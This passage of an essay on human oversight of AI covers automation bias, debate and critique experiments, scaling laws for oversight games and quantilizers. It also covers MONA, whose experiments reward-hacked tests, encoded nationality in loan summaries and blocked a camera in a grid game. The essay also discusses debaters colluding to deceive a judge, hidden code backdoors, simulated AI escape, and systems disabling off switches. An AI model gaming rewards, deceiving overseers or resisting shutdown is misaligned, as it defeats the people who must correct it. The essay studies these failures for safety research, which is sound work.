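A large Swedish trial gives a more encouraging example. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) compares this with a system in which AI helps allocate the work. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

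The software scored each examination for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists with their decisions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

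To see whether the new method was missing cancers, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI method was no worse. Screening with AI caught 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, of the cancers diagnosed at or between screenings, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI.

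Besides giving radiologists a verdict to accept or reject, the software directed their attention to the examinations most likely to need it. This is one of the design features that Sterz and colleagues expect to help overseers, and it may explain why the radiologists and the software did so well together.

However, the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. The *Lancet* results are strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but much weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. If the software wrongly gives a dangerous tumour a low score, only one radiologist will look at it, so these mistakes get the least human review.

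### How overseeing makes people worse at it

Most experiments last hours or days, but real overseers may do the job for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the abilities the work requires.

One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can develop for sensible reasons. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every two working weeks, and they probably have other work to do. In the override formula, this person's *h* and *f* both fall towards zero, so the office pays for a review while the final accuracy approaches that of the machine alone.

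AI agents often stop to ask for permission, and after many requests users develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request needs three minutes of review, a careful user would spend ten hours a day reviewing. The user also has their own work to do, and every refusal delays it.

Over time, people lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Beginners may never develop the skill. Even people hired to judge AI output can be tempted to hand that work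 to AI. McClune mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to grade them.

Poor oversight can also affect the system. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write smooth summaries whether or not its work is sound.

Overseer fatigue creates a further problem for any design that relies on the system's willingness to defer. As in the off-switch game, a confident system may defer only to an overseer who rarely errs. A tired overseer catches fewer mistakes, and the system may no longer have a reason to defer when they do catch one.

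The size of these effects is still uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of older kinds of automation, on users' own reports, and on early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. This difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't establish how much people would improve with experience.

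### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. The overseer can record their own decision before seeing the system's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence them. This helps keep the overseer's errors independent of the system's, but the overseer then has to do the whole task themselves. At important moments, the software can also prompt the overseer to say what evidence would change their mind.

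Asking overseers for approval less often reduces their fatigue. Developers can specify which actions an agent may take alone, let it finish a unit of work before asking for review, and have software check anything that doesn't need judgement. Employers can add breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long jobs into shifts. They can also preserve overseers' skills by having them regularly do the work without AI.

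Employers can also measure whether oversight is working. An overseer who approves ever more complex plans in ever less time has probably stopped reading them. A more direct test uses *canaries*, which are errors that the employer plants. If an overseer catches 30 out of 50, the employer knows that they miss about 40% of errors like these, and can give them a rest or more training. This monitoring is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to do well on the measurements without doing the job better. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to reward careful scrutiny and to keep the overseer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits when the system's output is approved.

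Several of these measures still work after an overseer's judgement has declined, because someone else schedules the breaks and plants the errors. But users may dislike software designed to stop them relying on it too much. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that people have thought of, so a high score is little evidence that an overseer would catch the errors a more capable system could hide.

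Even if all the remedies work, they mostly bring overseers back to what they can do when rested and well trained. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time when fully alert still has to know which quarter of their disagreements with the AI to act on.

### What a person can add

People can still contribute when a machine makes better decisions than they do, most clearly when they have information it lacks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been. Similarly, a caseworker may know that a claimant missed an appointment because the office sent the letter to the wrong address.

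This gives overseers a better rule for using the override. They should be slow to overrule a more accurate system when they only weigh the same evidence differently, and quicker to do so when they can name a relevant fact it lacks. The rule has limits, because people can persuade themselves that almost any detail justifies an override, and a system with access to more records will lack fewer facts.

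A person can also judge what counts as a good decision. A benefits system that minimises the total number of errors gives equal weight to paying an ineligible claimant and leaving an eligible one without money for food. If a caseworker thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, they should overturn a refusal even when they have only a one-in-four chance of being right. They are three times as likely to be wrong as right, but the wrongful refusal they might prevent is five times as bad as the wrongful payment they might cause. Accuracy will fall, but the results will be better by the caseworker's standard. If the office agrees with that standard, it would do better to build it into the system than to rely on each caseworker to apply it.

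Another common reason for involving a person is that someone should be accountable for decisions that harm people. But Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker with ten seconds to approve a decision they don't understand lacks at least one of these. Putting their name on the decision lets the office blame them for it, but doesn't make them morally responsible. Green also warns that human oversight lets vendors and agencies shift accountability onto low-level staff.

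Government decisions also need legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to them have reason to accept their authority. Green notes that public agencies get part of their legitimacy from using expertise and discretion to respond to individual circumstances, and that people tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair. Being able to explain their situation to someone with the power to change the outcome gives claimants a reason to accept the decision that greater accuracy can't provide. That reason is much weaker if the person always confirms what the system has decided.

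### Keeping human authority at a cost in accuracy

Some decisions belong to people whether or not they decide well. A patient may refuse an operation that a surgeon, or a machine, correctly predicts would help. Voters may choose a policy that experts think is a mistake. If a system could overrule people whenever it was more accurate, they would lose the right to decide for themselves, because their choices would stand only when they matched the system's.

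For other decisions, human authority can work as insurance. Accuracy figures describe how a system has performed on past cases, but overseers also want protection from rare disasters and from the possibility that the system's goal is wrong. Suppose that ordinary mistakes cost $1,000 each and that human review adds two of them per 100 decisions, an average cost of $20 per decision. Suppose also that one decision in 10,000 would do $1 million of damage. If reviewers catch half of these, review saves an average of $50 per decision, well above its cost. If they catch only one in ten, it saves $10, less than its cost. The break-even point is one in five, so the case for review as insurance depends on how well people catch rare, serious errors, and automation bias makes them bad at this.

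Keeping people in charge also harms some people. Judging by the trial, if Sweden insisted on two radiologists without AI, screening would find about 140 fewer cancers in every 100,000 women. Few of the women whose cancers were missed would think human control was worth it.

This counts against having a person decide every case, but people can still decide whether to use a system at all and what it should aim for. Green proposes that an agency should first justify its algorithm in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This gives people time to examine average results and argue about values, without having to outguess the machine on individual cases. Public review would not stop a harmful decision once the system was running, so the agency would still need another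 safeguard against mistakes too serious to wait for the next review.

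## Helping a weaker judge oversee a stronger system

A reviewer who can't tell which of a system's decisions are harmful may do better with help. *Bounded oversight* is oversight designed for an overseer with limited time, knowledge and ability. One form of it, *scalable oversight*, extends what such an overseer can evaluate, usually by having other AI systems find and explain possible mistakes. The best-studied method is debate.

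### A debate about one piece of code

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A person would then decide which gave the most true and useful information. Only one could win, so each would have a reason to expose the other's errors. Developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training.

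*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a company's software and another reviews it.

1. The coder claims that the change works.
2. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The coder traces the function through that input, step by step, and arrives at the right value.
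4. The reviewer picks one step, where the function calls a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder says.
5. The coder cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
7. The judge looks up which version the company runs.

The judge can settle the dispute without reading the rest of the change. If the reviewer is right about the version, the judge has found a fault. If the coder is right, the judge has ruled out only this objection. Its failure is good evidence that the code as a whole is sound only if the reviewer would have found and raised any serious fault.

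### Why lies should be harder to defend

Debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A coder who lies has to keep the story consistent down to a fact that the judge can look up, while the reviewer needs to find only one flaw in it.

If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle much harder questions than they could alone. A judge with limited time who reads an answer and its supporting evidence can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. Irving and colleagues show that with debate the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes.

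Debate can let a judge check a claim whose full proof would be too long to read. Suppose a chess grandmaster tells a novice that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A written proof would have to answer every possible defence. If the opponent has 30 legal replies to each of the first eleven moves, that makes 30¹¹ lines of play, or about 18 quadrillion. In a debate, a second grandmaster who doubts the claim chooses the defence, and the two play out a single line. The novice checks that the moves are legal and that the game ends in checkmate. But if the second grandmaster overlooks the one defence that works, the novice will accept a false claim.

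*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge of a debate needs to check very little. For any question that debate can settle, the amount of checking grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed amount.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a program that could use only six pixels of each image, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

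### Flaws that are too costly to find

Real debaters don't play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) points out that the original theory lets the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real computer could do for a large problem. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can feasibly find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose unplanned in their experiments with human debaters.

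Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so the debater splits the claim into three: no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59, and none from 60 to 89. An honest opponent can find the factor 83, challenge the third claim and win. But if the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, nobody can find a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If the dishonest debater splits each claim into ten, the opponent has a one-in-ten chance of challenging the false one in each round, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so three rounds in a row. A judge could run the quick test here, but most questions have no such test.

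One remedy is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, for the software change, the coder would have to document how every piece of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection, which gives up much of debate's efficiency.

Their own remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, makes the first debater find the mistake instead. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

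If the prover has split the false claim about the huge number into ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten and tries again, the estimate will be off by at most about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep the prover's average gain small using not much more computation than the prover.

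The method also rejects some true claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 10% chance of being wrong. By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of those favourable studies to be wrong, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being overturned. If every feasible argument for a true claim is too fragile, the judge will reject the claim. Overseers would lose some good decisions, but that is usually better than accepting bad ones.

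In the proof, the estimator's effort grows more than eightfold with each extra part, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The theorem assumes the judge's final ruling is correct, so it doesn't show how well debate works with a judge who makes mistakes.

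### When a critic helps

A simpler method, *critique*, has one system answer a question and another point out flaws in the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier research in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics sometimes pointed out flaws that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but the flaws in their own answers were harder to find.

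Elasky and colleagues had a model solve a problem and argue for its solution. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the model that solved the problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 41%.

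| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had verified for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 31% |
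| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. The gpt-oss judge verified 82% of its correct verdicts itself without a critic, but only 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but before relying on a critic, overseers could measure whether it identifies correct solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge tests its objections.

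Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. On problems like these, a single critique therefore seems to work as well as a debate. Later rounds could still matter when a dispute has to narrow over several steps, as it did with the software library, or when developers use debate in training.

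### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people. They wrote 100 pairs about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and given up.

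Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, participants said which statement they believed. The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Of those 92, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterward. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

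Debate therefore moved people in the right direction, but it didn't make them reliable, since two in five participants were still wrong afterward. If 92 people had chosen between the two options by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

In the consultancy version, one AI system argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, whether right or wrong. The number of participants who answered correctly fell from 41 to 39 out of 80, a change that could easily be chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

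Combining several people's judgements helped. Carro and colleagues put participants' answers into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.83% before the debate to 65.28% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not significantly improve the results further.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which could be chance. When the researchers told the judges to start from a belief that was right in half the cases, debate significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

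Most of the larger models also finished well ahead of the people, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. If so, people may have gained more than the models simply because they knew less about supersonic aircraft.

These participants didn't know which answer the AI believed, but a real overseer usually knows what the system has recommended. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments on this difference, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time.

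In the first, 192 people discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, but the difference wasn't significant. Reading both arguments seemed to help when the AI's answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

In the second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those who got the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 73% for ten people who worked without any AI. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims.

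GPT-4 is now an old model, and experts thought only about 40% of the points it suggested would help. A newer model would probably suggest better ones. But it would also make fewer obvious mistakes, such as the contradictions that many of the successful participants in the first experiment caught in GPT-3.5's answers.

### Crossing a large gap in steps

If a system is far more capable than its overseers, they might check it in stages, so that each capability gap is smaller. In *nested oversight*, people first check a model slightly more capable than the one they already trust. Once they trust the new model, they use it to check a stronger one, and so on. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related idea, *factored cognition*, in which a person splits a hard task into pieces small enough to handle.

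Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop or see through an opponent, the Houdini. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, then estimated how ability affected play in each role.

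These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a player 400 points behind has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. But a Guard 400 points behind in general ability may not be 400 points behind in a particular game, because the rules may favour the Guard and extra ability may help one role more than the other.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
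|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with the other villagers which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate gives the judge an advantage of less than two percentage points over a coin toss. It looks far better than the other games because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas a Guard playing at random would almost never win the others. The estimates are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart.

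The figures in the table already assume the best number of steps. Adding steps can help. Suppose that in some game the Guard would be 400 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general ability, and that general ability helps both roles equally. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the Guard loses this advantage and wins half the time. With one model halfway between them, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. With three steps it falls to 56%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game favours the Houdini even when the two are equally able, a single step is best.

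Overseers may also have to repeat the whole process for each new system. If the process works 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 repetitions.

Games like these can show which kinds of oversight improve as models improve. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because those backdoors were harder to spot. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. *Confirmation bias* offers a less encouraging explanation: the questions never got harder, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

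The success rates are poor estimates of the chance of controlling a real system. In Wargames, for example, the players wrote lists of actions and a third language model decided whether the AI had escaped. A model can be good at describing an escape without being able to carry one out. The Houdinis were also ordinary models that the researchers had told to deceive, and a system that became deceptive through training might behave differently.

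### Who checks the assistants

When overseers use AI systems to check another AI system, they also need a way to check the checkers. Adding another checker only postpones this problem. Nested oversight has the same problem, because a mistake at one step leaves the overseers with an untrustworthy checker for the next.

Debate offers a better answer, since the judge doesn't have to trust either side. In the software example, the judge could look up the library version even if both systems were willing to lie. This works as long as one of them exposes the other's lies, so it could fail if they cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate discourages this by making one side's gain the other's loss, much as an assistance game tries to make deference the system's best decision. But this only helps if each debater cares about winning. If both had learned another goal that the judge would object to, they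 might do better by keeping quiet about it.

Debaters can also fail to expose an error because neither has noticed it. If two copies of the Go program KataGo debated a position, both would probably miss the attack involving a ring of stones that human players have learned to use against KataGo. The judge would hear no objection and might take that as a sign that there was no error.

Shared errors weaken panels of judges in the same way. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. With seven such judges, this rises to 87%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

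Carro and colleagues saw signs of this in panels of AI judges that had read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.26% to 64.29% but didn't raise the accuracy of the single-model panels. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't show that the mix of models caused these differences. Models from different companies may also make the same errors if they were trained on similar data.

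Debate can also fail because of the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They also describe two recent training experiments. In one, debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

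### How far this weakens premise 3

These methods make premise 3 false for more decisions. Overseers can check a decision if another system can find its flaws and reduce the problem to a point the overseers can settle.

The limit then depends on the critic as well as the judge. In the successful pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so those judges did about as well as their critics but no better. If critics keep improving along with the systems they check, overseers could go on checking systems much more capable than themselves, provided that the critics report what they find and the overseers can still follow the final point. But if the system can hide flaws that no critic has the resources to find, premise 3 is true again, unless the overseers reject everything the system can't defend with a robust argument.

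Even an excellent critic can give a judge only limited help when there is no way to test whether a decision is right. It could expose a bad assumption in the forecast for a thirty-year investment, but the judge would still have to decide without knowing the outcome. If people disagree about whether a war criminal's remorse should count in his favour, a debate can clarify the disagreement, but the verdict will still depend on who is judging.

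## Limiting what the system is allowed to decide

Debate and critique help overseers evaluate more decisions. Another form of bounded oversight keeps the system away from decisions they can't evaluate. Designers can limit how hard the system searches for the best action, how far ahead it plans, or which decisions it may make at all. Each limit reduces the system's performance somewhat, so a company with competitors has a reason to loosen it.

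### Choosing at random from good actions

A system that maximises a flawed score tends to find the actions where the flaw matters most. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system she called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent, rather than always picking the highest-ranked. The distribution might be actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them.

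Suppose a delivery company has 10,000 schedules written by its dispatchers and treats them as equally likely. Ten of them would exhaust a driver badly enough to cause a crash, but the scheduling system scores only time and fuel, so its scores don't show which ten. A schedule picked at random has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. A maximiser picks the highest-scoring schedule, which may well be one of the ten. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring schedules. Even if all ten dangerous schedules are among them, the chance of a crash is 10%.

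The same reasoning works for any trusted distribution. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the distribution gives to action *a*, and let *q* be the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Because it discards everything outside the top *q* and scales up the rest to fill the gap, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

If *c*(*a*) is the hidden cost of an action, and is never negative, then multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

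Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If *q* = 0.01 and the trusted distribution's expected cost is 0.001, the limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Overseers can rely on this bound without knowing what the hidden harm is, so it is attractive when they can't check decisions. The bound also limits resistance to shutdown. If dispatchers would disable an off switch once in a million decisions, this quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000, however much fuel that would save.

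The bound is much weaker over many choices. If the scheduler picks a new schedule every day at the worst-case risk of 0.1, it will probably cause a crash within a week, whereas the dispatchers would take nearly two years to reach a 50% chance of one. The bound is weaker still for harm that needs several unusual steps, because the factor of 100 applies to each step. If dispatchers would make three particular bad choices in a row once in a billion times, the quantilizer might make them once in a thousand.

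Designers can avoid this by having the system rank month-long plans, which keeps the factor at 100 for the month, but they lose most of the benefit. If the time saved each day follows a bell curve and the days are independent, choosing from the top 1% every day gains about 2.7 standard deviations a day, while choosing from the top 1% of 30-day plans gains about 0.5.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose the slower half of the schedules each do 100 units of hidden good, perhaps because drivers have time to check on elderly customers, and the faster half each do 100 units of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but the quantilizer picks only harmful schedules. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation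 of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with flawed scores. In one, the real aim was for a simulated one-legged robot to travel, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary trained system leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved the real aim better than ordinary systems in all three games. However, they clearly beat imitation only in the robot game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. These results are some evidence that quantilizers prevent gaming of the score, but much weaker evidence that they improve on imitating people.

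Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe, but asks where trusted distributions come from. Human decisions are a natural choice, but using them limits what the system can achieve. For the quantilizer to find a plan that people would think of once in a million tries, *q* would have to be about a millionth, and the cost bound would then be a million times the base cost. It would never choose a plan that people would never think of. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that making a system optimise less in general would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

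### Rewarding each step without waiting for the result

The same DeepMind document is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for everything that follows from it, so the system can learn to take a pointless-looking step now because it pays off ten steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Training adjusts each step to maximise only

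immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

This targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets an undeserved score through two or more steps that would not have worked separately. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because a step that only prepares for something they haven't thought of will look useless to them. It therefore earns no approval, and it gets no credit for the later payoff.

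Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less of this reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

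In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English woman than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

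The third was a small grid game where the system is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so a system that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Using the original researchers' published data, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that an ordinarily trained network cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. A network trained with MONA cheated 0% of the time and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

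These results depend on the overseer judging steps by how good they look, not by how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results in the loan task, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and scoring the copy's decision. The model being trained quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Overseers who use MONA must therefore ignore outcomes, which are usually their most helpful evidence.

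The overseer's judgement also has to be good enough to teach the task. In the grid game, the overseer's approval came from a perfect calculation of each move's value. Heath replaced this with approval that a program had learned from examples. With the best version, the system still did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap.

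MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also gives the system an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself.

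MONA affects whether obedience can be the system's best decision. The bottle-counting controller resists reprogramming because it counts the bottles it will make later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA's training objective, a system has no incentive to control anything that happens after its current step. It would gain nothing by disabling its off switch today to earn more reward tomorrow, unless the overseer approved of disabling the switch. Training would therefore no longer supply one of the reasons for premise 5. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might have picked up other aims elsewhere, and that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that it won't act on those aims.

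### Narrow tasks and reversible actions

The simplest limit is on what the system can do. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a data centre and may choose any settings within a safe range. Its overseers judge the range once instead of judging each setting. The limit rules out any gains from settings outside the range, but these may be small if engineers already know the equipment well.

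This works less well for a system that uses a computer, because it can get the same result in so many ways. A rule against permanently deleting a file doesn't stop it from replacing the contents with blanks. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that safe ranges are hard to construct in the real world and that this method won't be enough for the general-purpose agents many companies are building.

Limiting a system to reversible actions lets overseers act on evidence that arrives after a decision. If an office holds every payment for two days, it can still stop a mistaken payment when a supplier complains on the first day. But someone has to notice the mistake within two days, and suppliers wait longer for all the correct payments. Actions that can be reversed individually may also be irreversible in combination. A shop can undo any single price rise, but if it loses customers after a year of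 price rises, it may not get them back.

### Decisions reserved for people

Overseers can also keep certain decisions for themselves and leave the system to carry them out. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) applies this to software teams whose AI agents produce more code than people can read. Instead of reviewing the changes, people review a shorter list of decisions and contracts, which are agreements between parts of the software, such as what units a number is in. Automatic checks, or "gates", then compare every change with the list.

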